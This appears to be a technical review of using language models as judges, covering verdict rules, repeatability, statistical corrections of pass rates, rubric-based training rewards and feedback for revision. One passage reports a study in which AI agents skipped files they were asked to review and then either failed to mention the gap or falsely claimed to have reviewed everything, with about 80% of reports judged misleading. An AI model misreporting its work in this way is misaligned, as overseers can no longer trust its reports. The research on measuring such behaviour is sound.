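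The team could also have a second model confirm each finding before the rule uses it. If that removed four-fifths of the false alarms, the rate per check would fall from 2% to 0.4%, and the rule would wrongly reject 7.7% of sound outputs. The second model would probably also dismiss some real defects, which would raise the miss rate.

### A fact-checker that derives its verdict in code

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested a system that confirms findings and then computes the verdict from them. They gave it 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers have investigated. Each claim came with a fixed set of passages, usually eight, which mixed the relevant evidence with passages about other claims. The possible verdicts were "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not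 enough information".

The system, which the researchers call a Tribunal, works as follows:

1. Two models separately propose findings. Each finding quotes one or more passages and says whether they support or refute the claim.
2. Software checks that every quotation appears in the passage it cites.
3. An auditor, another call to a language model, reads the quotations without knowing which side the finding took. It decides whether they show the claim to be true, show it to be false or do neither.
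4. Software admits the finding if the auditor's reading matches the original one and the finding satisfies several further rules, such as comparing figures from the same period.
5. If all the admitted findings support the claim, the verdict is "supported". If they all refute it, the verdict is "refuted". If there are some of each, the verdict is "conflicting evidence". If there are none, the system abstains.

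The researchers compared the Tribunal with a single judge and with the majority verdict of five runs of that judge. They also tried a combination in which the Tribunal's verdict replaced the judge's unless the Tribunal abstained or failed to finish. All four methods used Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, with its reasoning switched off:

| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Approximate tokens per claim |
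|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 186 | 3,800 |
| Majority of five runs | 196 | 18,700 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,200 |
| Single judge, with the Tribunal's verdict where it reached one | 195 | 21,000 |

The Tribunal did worse than the single judge mainly because it abstained on 132 claims. The researchers counted each abstention as "not enough information", which was correct for only 34 of them. The single judge gave the correct verdict on 63 of the 132.

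The Tribunal reached a verdict on 166 claims and was right on 130 of them, while the judge was right on 121. Replacing the judge's verdicts on these claims with the Tribunal's corrected 16 mistakes and introduced seven, a net gain of three percentage points (95% confidence interval 0 to 6). Taking the majority of five runs gained about as much for a similar number of tokens, but the Tribunal also leaves a record of quotations that a person can check.

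#### Why the system abstained

The two proposing models proposed 388 findings, and the software admitted 208. Of the other 180, the auditor judged that the quotations in 129 neither supported nor refuted the claim, and that those in 27 showed the opposite of what the proposer had said. It agreed with the remaining 24, but one of the fixed rules blocked them.

Some of the blocked findings were sound. One claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, but the passages gave figures of 8.2%, 10% and 10.9%. Three different single judges correctly answered "refuted", while the Tribunal abstained in every version tested. In one version, both proposers cited the three figures and the auditor agreed that they refuted the claim. But a rule required the claim to state the period of any comparison, and this claim did not. A person would probably have seen that the missing period did not matter.

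The rule for conflicting evidence was also hard to satisfy, because the auditor had to accept findings on both sides. The Tribunal got none of the 45 conflicting claims right, while the single judge got seven.

#### What the rule could not correct

The software could confirm that a quotation was genuine, but not that it was about the claim. In a second experiment, the researchers removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A passage about an unrelated news story mentioned "a prank website called React 365". Both proposers quoted it as refuting the claim, the auditor agreed, and the software returned "refuted". Across all 300 claims, the Tribunal still reached a verdict on 38, compared with 43 for the single judge.

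The result also depended on how strict the model was, even though the rule was fixed. The researchers tried different models as proposers and auditors. Versions with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85–95% of claims, even when their proposers differed, but versions with the same proposer and auditors of different sizes did so on only 72–75%. When the 9B model proposed the findings, the 9B auditor accepted 106 that supported a claim, while a 27B auditor accepted 68. The 27B model was also less likely than the 9B model to call claims "supported" as a single judge. Its strictness affected the verdict through the findings it accepted, much as a judge's severity labels would under the simpler rules.

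Pavlíček and colleagues did not have people check whether the admitted findings justified the verdicts. In an earlier comparison, they read three cases in which the Tribunal corrected the judge and found that two of the corrections rested on unsound reasoning. The Tribunal was right in 78% of the cases where it reached a verdict, so it was right for good reasons in at most 78% of them.

Unlike the single judge, the Tribunal also had separate proposers, checked its quotations and used an auditor that was not told which side a finding took, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of computing the verdict in code. To do that, researchers would need to give the same findings to a model and to a fixed rule, then compare both verdicts with the correct one. Neither Pavlíček and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues ran that comparison.

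## How repeatable is each output, and can its errors be corrected?

A fixed rule always turns the same findings into the same verdict, but the judge may report different findings on a second run. Developers usually try to prevent this by using one version of the model and setting its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. These steps don't make a judge fully repeatable, probably because commercial services process requests in batches, and tiny rounding differences depend on which requests share a batch.

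### Verdicts from repeated runs

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured how much variation remains. Four judges compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer and picked the better one or declared a tie. Each judge repeated every comparison ten times. The table shows how often two runs disagreed:

| Judge | Arena-Hard (5,000 comparisons) | AlpacaEval 2 (8,050 comparisons) |
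|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

On most comparisons, the answer never changed between runs. Gemini's answer changed at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those, two runs gave different answers about 40% of the time. The true rates may be higher, because the provider could have returned some stored answers instead of running the judge again. Stored answers might also explain part of Haiku's consistency.

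Much of the variation cancelled out in the totals. With Gemini as the judge, the same five models ranked highest in all ten runs. With Sonnet 4.5, the top three differed in more than half of all pairs of runs because several models were nearly tied.

Ayyagari also had the judges score single answers from 1 to 10, then checked which of two models scored higher. The result changed between runs more often than the direct comparisons did, in 0.7% of cases for Haiku and up to 14.7% for Sonnet 4.6. This doesn't show that scores are less repeatable than verdicts, because each result combines the noise in two scores and the questions were different.

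A second experiment repeated verdicts on single outputs. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to review collections of files, and the agents often skipped some. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read each agent's report alongside a record of the files the agent had opened, then decided whether the agent had admitted skipping files, failed to mention it or falsely claimed to have reviewed everything.

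The judge gave the same verdict all eight times on 705 of 774 reports (91%). On 43 of the other 69, its verdicts varied between a false claim and a failure to mention the gap, both of which are misleading. Asking only whether each report was misleading might have left about 26 with inconsistent verdicts. The share of reports judged misleading hardly changed, from 80.4% in the original run to an average of 81.1% across the repeats.

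### Answers that software cannot read

A verdict is useless if software can't find it in the judge's response. In an early trial, Ayyagari let the judges write freely and give the verdict at the end. About 24% of Gemini's responses had no readable verdict, compared with almost none of Haiku's. Gemini hit the length limit before reaching the verdict, apparently because it kept repeating itself. Ayyagari gave Gemini the smallest possible reasoning allowance, so the rate is not typical of the model.

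The main experiment used structured output, in which the provider's software forces the response into a fixed layout. The layout was an explanation followed by a field that could contain only "A", "B" or "tie". Failures fell to about 0%, and the judge could still reason before giving its verdict. The layout alone may not explain the improvement, since a judge can still get stuck while writing the explanation.

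Discarding unreadable responses can make a judge look more accurate than it is. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 210 short science answers against checklists of ten points. Software could not read 30 of the judge's responses, including all 28 for two of the questions. On the remaining 180, the judge got 4.7% of the checks wrong. If every missing check counts as an error, the rate rises to 18.3%.

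If a verdict is missing, counting it as a fail creates false alarms and counting it as a pass creates misses. When the judge lists findings, the software must also distinguish an unreadable list from an empty one, or it will pass work that the judge may have criticised.

### Lists from repeated runs

Few studies measure how much a judge's list of findings changes from run to run. The most detailed is *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), from Snyk, which sells a security scanner. The study had five configurations of Claude look for security flaws in ten small JavaScript projects, five times each.

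Of the 158 distinct findings that matched one from Snyk's scanner, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that did not match, only 22 appeared in all five, and 80 appeared in just one. Based on these counts, a matched finding from one run had about a 95% chance of appearing in another given run, compared with 54% for an unmatched one.

The matching rules exaggerate the contrast. A finding matched the scanner's if it named the same type of flaw anywhere in the project. Two unmatched findings counted as the same only if they also agreed on the file and line, so a judge that moved a finding by one line appeared to have found something new. Results also varied a lot between configurations. At medium effort, Claude Opus 4.6 produced five unmatched findings, all of which appeared more than once, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 60, of which 37 appeared only once.

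*SWR-Bench* (2025), a code-review benchmark, also found that lists of findings vary between runs. When one model reviewed the same code changes five times, it identified only 27 of the known problems in all five runs.

Totals can stay steady between runs while the individual findings change. In *ReproRepo* (2026), AI agents looked for problems that would stop others from reproducing published research. By the more generous of two measures, GPT-5.5 found at least one known problem in 89.7%, 89.0% and 90.5% of papers across three runs. But small differences between methods may not hold up. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) tested whether models find more errors when reviewing work in a fresh conversation. The paper first reported that this method ranked highest in all three runs, but a correction reduced that to one.

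### Repeatable mistakes

In Snyk's test, counting how many runs reported a finding could not have distinguished a false finding from one that was probably real. In one project, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a database. The finding was wrong, because the code only printed the command and had no database to attack. In another project, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that the scanner had missed, and this one was probably real.

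Statistics borrowed from educational testing can be just as misleading. One of them, KR-20, measures whether the items on a test rank students consistently. Applied to a judge's checklist, it is:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

In the KR-20 formula, K is the number of checks, pⱼ is the share of answers that pass check j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The formula doesn't use the correct answers. If all the answers are about equally good, s² is small and KR-20 is low, even for a perfect judge.

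Zhu built the science answers from prepared sentences and so knew which points each one contained. This made it possible to calculate the same statistics for the judge and for a hypothetical scorer that never makes a mistake. The last three rows assume that an answer needs five of the ten points to pass:

| Statistic | Judge | Error-free scorer |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
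| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Share of pass-fail decisions that are correct | 0.928 | 1 |

The judge scores higher than the perfect scorer on two of the statistics. The dependability index depends on how far the answers' scores lie from the pass mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how well decisions would hold up if the checklist were one sample from a larger set of possible questions. Both are useful for designing a test, but neither measures how often the judge is right.

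In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.7% and changed only how much the answers varied in quality. The reliability coefficient KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu raises a similar objection to the 0.7 threshold that Choi and colleagues used in their item response study, since their reliability figure also depends on which outputs the judge scores.

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires some outputs with known answers. In Zhu's test, the known answers also showed where to look for problems, because five of the 130 checklist questions accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors.

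### Correcting a pass rate

Once people have measured a judge's error rates, they can correct its overall pass rate. Let t be the true pass rate, a the false alarm rate and m the miss rate. The judge passes a share 1 − a of the sound outputs and a share m of the defective ones, so the observed pass rate is:

q = t(1 − a) + (1 − t)m = m + t(1 − a − m)

Rearranging gives the true pass rate:

t = (q − m) / (1 − a − m)

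In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

Zhu's judge wrongly passed 10.4% of the checks that should have failed and wrongly failed 0.1% of those that should have passed. If it passes 60% of checks, the corrected rate is:

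(0.600 − 0.104) / (1 − 0.001 − 0.104) = 0.496 / 0.895 = 55.4%

The judge passes 600 out of 1,000 checks, and about 46 of those 600 should have failed. The correction does not show which 46, so it can improve a report on a product's quality but not the decision to block a particular reply.

A judge's errors also make improvements look smaller than they are. If a judge has a miss rate (m) of 30% and a false alarm rate (a) of 10%, the measured change in the pass rate is 1 − a − m = 0.6 times the true change, so a real improvement of ten percentage points appears as six. This judge overstates the pass rate when the true rate is below 75% and understates it when the true rate is higher.

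Error rates can correct a pass rate only if both describe the same kind of decision. Zhu's rates apply to single checks, so they can't correct the share of whole answers that pass. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a judge that monitors AI agents handling customers' transactions, acknowledges a similar mismatch. Its miss rate counts types of failure, but the judge flags individual turns of a conversation, so the paper presents its corrected figures only as an illustration.

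#### How many labels the correction needs

The estimates of a and m are uncertain. Zhu's 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 5.5% to 15.5%, which alone puts the corrected pass rate anywhere from 57.7% to 52.7%. The interval is more than twice as wide as it would be if the errors were independent, because they cluster in a few questions.

For independent errors, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is:

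[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − t)² m(1 − m)/n_d + t² a(1 − a)/n_s] / (1 − a − m)²

Here n is the number of outputs that only the judge assessed, and n_d and n_s are the numbers of defective and sound outputs that people labelled. Running the judge on more outputs shrinks only the first term. Because the formula divides by (1 − a − m)², correcting a weak judge takes a lot of data. If a and m add up to 1, the judge passes sound and defective outputs equally often, so no correction is possible.

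Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce a confidence interval less than ten points wide, for a judge with a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The example is favourable because the corrected pass rate is zero and the interval can't extend below that. If the same judge passes 60% of outputs, the formula implies that an interval this narrow takes about 640 labels, half of them on defective outputs. Labelling a random sample by hand, without the judge, would take only about 384.

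Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than using the labels alone. For a judge with equal false alarm and miss rates and unlimited outputs to assess, their formula gives:

| Each error rate | True pass rates at which the correction is more precise |
|---|---|
| 15% | None |
| 10% | 17–83% |
| 5% | 6–94% |
| 2% | 2–98% |

None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier task. For a product that works 97% of the time, even a judge with 5% error rates removes more precision than it adds.

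With too few labels, the correction can give impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended products and films existed in a catalogue. For films, one of the error rates was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The labelling form also showed the judge's verdict, which may have influenced people to agree with it and made the judge look more accurate.

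A method called PPI++ avoids some of these problems by starting from the human labels:

t = L + λ(Q − Q_L)

L is the pass rate that people gave the labelled outputs, Q_L is the judge's pass rate on the same outputs, and Q is its pass rate on the rest. As the judge gets worse, the weight λ approaches zero and the estimate approaches L. This method requires the labelled outputs to resemble the rest. Lee and colleagues show that a simpler version, with λ fixed at 1, becomes biased if defects are more common in one set than the other. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works in that case, as long as a and m are the same in both sets.

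#### When the error rates differ

Suppose two versions of a support chatbot both answer 80% of questions correctly. The judge wrongly fails 10% of each version's correct replies. It also wrongly passes 10% of version A's incorrect replies and 30% of version B's, perhaps because B's mistakes are worded more fluently. As a result, it passes 74% of A's replies and 78% of B's. Correcting both pass rates with the error rates measured on A gives 80% for A and 85% for B, which widens the gap from four points to five even though the two versions are equally accurate.

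Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case. Two judges marked answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small models. Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates of its lead in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the separate correction:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
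|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 (−64 to 53) | −6.6 (−64 to 35) |
| PPI++ with separate labels | 14.9 | 13.7 |

Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made an already wrong estimate worse, and the resulting confidence intervals excluded the true value. With Mistral Large as the judge, 1 − a − m, which measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left the intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead.

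Checking whether the error rates differ between models is sensible but not sufficient. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no significant difference in 1 − a − m between the two models, whose true accuracy differed by 0.3 points. Applying the same correction to both still made Gemma appear 5.7 or 8.9 points less accurate than the other model.

Updating the judge also changes its error rates. For example, the pass rate of MagicSchool's factual accuracy judge collapsed in a day after an update. A team can measure the new error rates by running the updated judge on the old labelled outputs, which takes no new human work.

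### Correcting a list of findings

A list needs two corrections, one for invented defects and one for missed defects. The estimated number of real defects is:

reported findings × finding precision ÷ finding recall

Suppose a judge reports 300 findings in a month of support replies. People check a sample and decide that 70% are real, so about 210 of the findings are real defects. If the judge finds 60% of all defects, the replies contained about 350, and the judge missed about 140.

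People can estimate precision by labelling the findings. Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on defects that nobody has reported. One solution is to plant defects, which gives an exact count. Smyth and colleagues recorded each planted defect with every file and line needed to identify it. They confirmed that a model reported the defect when given just those files, but not when they repaired the defect or withheld one of the files. However, the judge may find planted defects easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

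Another option is capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If two reviewers find n₁ and n₂ real defects, and k of them are the same, one estimate of the total is:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (k + 1) − 1

If one reviewer lists 20 defects, another lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 29.5. The reviewers found 25 between them, so by that estimate four or five remain. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces the method's use in software inspection. In one early test, researchers put 15 to 29 known defects back into each of four requirements documents to compare the estimates with the known totals.

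The formula assumes that reviewers find defects independently, but two runs of the same judge are not independent. In Snyk's test, Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort matched the same 25 scanner findings in all five runs. From any two of those runs, the formula gives an estimate of exactly 25, which implies that nothing was missed, but this configuration missed about a third of the scanner's findings. Using different models may not solve the problem. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, found that two AI reviewers' criticisms of the same scientific paper overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

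Mistakes in matching defects have the opposite effect on the estimate. If nobody recognises two of the ten shared defects as shared, the estimate rises from 29.5 to 36.

Findings that appear only once can help estimate how many of the next run's findings will be new. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) estimates the chance that the next encounter will involve a new defect by dividing the number of defects that users have encountered exactly once by the total number of encounters. In a simulation with 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure was 27.7%. By the same logic, about 23% of the unmatched findings in a sixth run of Snyk's test would be new. This estimate covers only what the same judge would report, so it includes false alarms and leaves out any defect the judge can't recognise.

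### The cost of labels

The next table compares how much labelling people would have to do to estimate each quantity to within about five percentage points. It assumes independent errors, a true pass rate of 50%, a judge with a 30% miss rate and a 10% false alarm rate, and a finding precision of 70%.

| Quantity | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Pass rate, without the judge | 384 verdicts |
| Pass rate, with the judge's verdicts corrected | 640 verdicts |
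| Corrected pass rates for two systems with different error rates | 640 verdicts for each |
| Corrected pass rates for ten separate checks | 640 answers for each check |
| Finding precision | 323 findings |
| Finding recall | A set of planted defects, or a full search of many outputs |

Estimating precision takes fewer labels than correcting a pass rate, but each label can take longer. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. They judged in turn whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant, and whether it had enough evidence. At that rate, labelling 323 findings would take 51 hours and would still leave recall unknown. A person could mark 640 short replies like the one about the kettle in about 11 hours, at a minute each.

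Verdicts can be harder to label than individual findings. In both 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review some of the same submissions, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. With so little agreement about which papers should pass, there is no dependable true pass rate to use in correcting a judge's verdicts. An expert may still be able to establish whether a particular criticism is correct.

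## Which format helps most when judgements train or revise a model?

Developers also use judgements to improve models. In training, software turns the judge's output into a reward, a number that the model learns to increase, so findings have to become a score first. A model can also revise its answer without any training, by reading the findings directly.

### From criterion checks to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to get a reward from a rubric. The judge can read the whole rubric and return one overall score, or it can check each criterion separately and let software compute a weighted share:

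reward = weights of the criteria met ÷ weights of all the criteria

A common training method, GRPO, then has the model write several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives the formula:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model writes eight replies to the customer with the kettle, and the rubric gives the deadline a weight of 3 and the other criteria a weight of 1:

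| Replies | Deadline right | Postage right | Polite | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | Yes | No | Yes | 0.8 | +0.47 |
| One | Yes | No | No | 0.6 | −0.28 |
| One | No | No | No | 0 | −2.56 |

The model learns to avoid the wrong deadline and, to a lesser extent, rudeness. It learns nothing about postage, because all eight replies fail that check. The six best replies have the same reward, so 15 of the 28 pairs are tied.

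Suppose one of those six replies says that the customer "may have to pay" the postage, which is half right. A true/false judge still fails it. A judge that rates each criterion from 0 to 10 might give it a 5, which raises its reward to 0.9 and its advantage to 0.78. The advantage of each of the other five drops to 0.41, so training now favours mentioning postage.

If all eight replies have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) points out that this happens even when the shared reward is high, so the model learns less from a fixed rubric as it improves. Ties also occur when every answer is wrong. *ARBOR* (2026), which trains search agents, added rubric scores to a reward for the final answer, and this produced differing rewards in 32–42% of the groups that had been tied.

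How often ties occur depends on the subject and the weights of the criteria. With eight answers per question, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found ties in 5.8% of pairs in medicine and 20.6% in science. Changing the weights lowered these shares to 3.6% and 19.1%.

A finer reward does not always train a better model. *AdvancedIF* (2025), which tests whether models follow complex instructions, compared three rewards:

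| Reward | Test score after training |
|---|---|
| 1 if the answer meets every criterion, otherwise 0 | 58.1 |
| Average of the other two rewards | 55.7 |
| Share of criteria met | 53.6 |

The researchers suggest that the all-or-nothing reward did better because it matches how the benchmark marks answers, and because mistakes on individual checks add noise to the share. Like the averages discussed earlier, a weighted sum also lets a model offset a serious failure with easy successes, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), a reward for covering the rubric led the model to meet 15.0 percentage points more of the criteria about what to include, but 3.2 points fewer of those about what to avoid.

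### Training with different judge formats

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compares several judge formats in this kind of training. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and scientific questions, with eight answers per question. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger gpt-oss-20b. Then gpt-oss-120b graded the trained models on two medical and two scientific tests. With two models, two judges and four tests, any two formats can be compared 16 times.

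By default, the judge checked one criterion per call and wrote a critique before answering true or false. The researchers changed one feature at a time. The table averages their published scores over both trained models and all four tests, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Judge's output | Qwen2.5-3B as judge | gpt-oss-20b as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Critique, then true/false (default) | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| True/false, then critique | 35.9 | 35.3 |
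| True/false only | 34.9 | 35.0 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 34.4 | 36.3 |
| Default, but all criteria in one call | 32.9 | 34.8 |

No change moved an average by as much as two points, and many of the individual differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

#### True/false or a rating

Training with ratings produced a better model than training with the default in 10 of the 16 comparisons. It did so in seven of the eight comparisons with gpt-oss-20b as the judge, but in only three of the eight with Qwen2.5-3B. The 16 results are not independent, because each trained model was evaluated on two tests. Ratings also produced fewer tied pairs in all eight combinations of model, judge and subject, as expected from the kettle example.

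However, the comparison may not isolate the effect of the scale, because the published rating prompt puts the score before the explanation, whereas the default true/false prompt puts the explanation first. When the true/false answer also comes first, ratings win only seven of 16 comparisons, all with gpt-oss-20b. They lose all eight comparisons with Qwen2.5-3B, so a finer scale may help only if the judge is good enough to use it.

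The researchers also checked the judgements against labels from three stronger models. With gpt-oss-20b, ratings were less accurate than true/false answers in all four settings, even though training on ratings usually produced better models. True/false answers also matched their critiques better than ratings did in seven of eight settings.

Ratings were more stable than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings, both when the judge repeated its work and when the prompt made it stricter or more lenient. But the stability measure favours ratings, because it counts a one-point change as 90% agreement. A judge that wavers between ratings of 4 and 6 gets 80%, but if the same doubt makes it waver between true and false, it gets zero. The accuracy figures are not strictly comparable either, because a rating of 8 loses credit when the reference is 10, while a verdict of "true" loses none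 when the reference is "true".

#### The position of the critique

Putting the verdict before the critique produced the best model after training in 12 of 16 comparisons, including two ties. These were all eight comparisons with Qwen2.5-3B and four of the eight with gpt-oss-20b. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then base its verdict on it. In Mahmud's hardware tests, by contrast, stronger judges raised fewer false alarms when they gave their reasons first, so reasoning before the verdict may help only when the reasoning is sound.

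Verdict-first judgements also matched their critiques better in seven of eight settings. They were more lenient than the default, correctly accepting more criteria that the answer met but also wrongly accepting more that it didn't. Judgements were most repeatable when the judge gave no critique.

Ties do not explain these results. With Qwen2.5-3B, putting the verdict first increased the share of tied pairs in all four settings, yet it trained better models. In the most extreme case, gpt-oss-20b without critiques gave all eight answers the same reward in 39% of the medical groups, compared with 6% by default. The resulting Qwen3-1.7B scored 26.2 and 32.3 on the medical tests, almost the same as the default's 26.1 and 32.1. The tie rates come from a single training run, but they suggest that many groups can be tied without much harm to the trained model.

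#### One criterion or all of them

Judging all the criteria in one call gave a better model than separate calls in only six of 16 comparisons. It also lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made repeated answers less consistent in seven. Most of the decline was in the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B. On science questions, the share of groups with identical rewards rose from 5% to 25% for one trained model and from 3% to 34% for the other. Qwen2.5-3B became more lenient, especially on criteria early in the list, while gpt-oss-20b changed little. Rao and Callison-Burch likewise found little difference between separate and combined calls with newer judges.

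#### How far the results extend

The researchers repeated the comparisons with Qwen2.5-7B as both the judge and the trained model. Using ratings and putting the verdict first each beat the default on three of four tests, while batching did better than the default on two and worse on two. These figures come from the best checkpoint in each run, which makes small differences even less certain.

The trained models are all small by current standards, and larger ones might respond differently. The accuracy results are based on the votes of three other models instead of people. One of the three, gpt-oss-120b, also checked whether critiques matched verdicts and graded the trained models. If it makes systematic errors, they affect several of the study's measures, and a judge from the same family, such as gpt-oss-20b, may look better than it is.

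### Using a judge without training

The same study tested three ways for a judge to improve answers without training, on 200 medical and 200 scientific questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers, with gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3-30B as the judge:

- Choosing: the judge scored several complete answers from 0 to 100, and software kept the best. This beat a single answer in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with four answers and 17.2 with 40.
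- Revision: the judge used the rubric to pick one to three general kinds of improvement, such as checking facts or covering every part of the question. In a separate call without the rubric, it wrote concrete feedback. One revision raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.
- Beam search: the judge scored unfinished answers after each line, and the model continued only the most promising ones. This beat a single answer in 17 of 24 settings but made Llama's science answers worse at every search size.

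Scoring an unfinished answer is harder because the judge has to guess how it will end. None of these experiments compared output formats, and the revision test had no second attempt without feedback. The results therefore show that a judge can help a model revise, but not that its findings help more than a verdict alone.

### Do findings help a model revise?

Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, made that comparison on tasks that depend on specialist knowledge. Five models each worked on 30 tasks, with up to five attempts. The table shows how many of the criteria that failed on the first attempt were met in the best later one:

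| What the model received | Failed criteria repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only a fresh start each time | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the verdict that they failed | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model that had not seen the rubric | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model that had seen the rubric | 73.8% |

Describing defects helped no more than saying "failed" unless the critic had the grader's rubric. But a critic with the rubric also reveals part of it to the model, so the 73.8% partly measures how well models follow new instructions.

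A bare verdict can be enough when the model can work out the defect itself. On two coding benchmarks, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 only that its program had failed raised its success rate by 17 to 26 points over independent attempts. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the difference was at most 3.3 points.

A model may not fix a problem even when the feedback identifies it precisely. In one task, GPT-5.2 played a side-hustle adviser that had to decline unrelated questions, and a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant. The feedback was that the model had answered instead of declining. GPT-5.2 kept answering in all five attempts and changed only the painting job it recommended. Yen and colleagues used a model to classify 842 revisions across four benchmarks. It classified 44% as addressing all the feedback, 34% as addressing some and 22% as addressing none. Some revisions that addressed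 all the feedback still failed because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met.

A bare verdict can also encourage needless changes. *CriticGEC* (2026) trained a critic to help a model correct Chinese grammar. Detailed critiques raised the model's score from 19.0 to 46.4 on a measure that weights precision more heavily than recall. Telling the model only that its answer was incorrect helped it find slightly more errors, but also led it to change much more text that was already correct. An untrained critic gave reasons but still lowered performance, so detail helps only if it is accurate.

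#### How much detail to include

Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback as an Interface*, varied the detail while keeping the judge's score, main criticism and recommendation the same. Seven models with 7 to 27 billion parameters translated parliamentary sentences and revised them after reading short or long versions of the feedback. An automatic measure of translation quality gave these averages:

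| Translation | Quality |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.46 |
| Revised after short feedback | 83.30 |
| Revised after the judge's unedited feedback | 82.13 |
| Revised after long feedback | 80.67 |

Short feedback beat long feedback in all 42 combinations of model and language pair, but on average neither improved the original. The averages come from overlapping sets of different sizes, so the 0.16-point gap between the first two rows means little. In a separate test, asking for a second version without giving feedback raised quality by 0.39 points.

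The judges were fairly weak models, and many of the translations were already good, so revision had more room to make them worse than to improve them. Unedited feedback did help with German-to-Chinese translation, where the original translations were among the worst. The study had no score-only condition, so it shows that a short finding does less damage than a long one, but not that a short finding works better than a score.

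#### Turning findings into new candidates

When a judge chooses among several answers, its findings usually go to waste. Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, reuse them in five steps:

1. The judge marks each answer against a list of criteria as satisfied, violated or unknown, and picks a winner.
2. If every answer scores poorly or too many marks are unknown, the model writes three more: a repair of the winner, a repair of the runner-up and a solution with a new approach.
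3. The model receives the findings as possible problems to re-examine and may ignore any that lack support.
4. Software removes duplicates and invalid answers, including programs that fail the public tests.
5. The judge compares the original winner with the new answers.

With two models and eight benchmarks, this method beat an existing selection method in nine of 16 settings, tied in four and lost in three. Most differences were under two percentage points.

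Selecting among existing answers cannot help when they are all wrong. On coding problems where all five initial programs were wrong, the new method found a correct one for 18 of 117 problems with Gemma 4 31B and 7 of 215 with Qwen3-32B. But on problems with at least one correct initial program, it returned a wrong one 18 times with Gemma and 8 times with Qwen. It therefore solved no more problems overall than a perfect selector would have solved by choosing from the initial programs.

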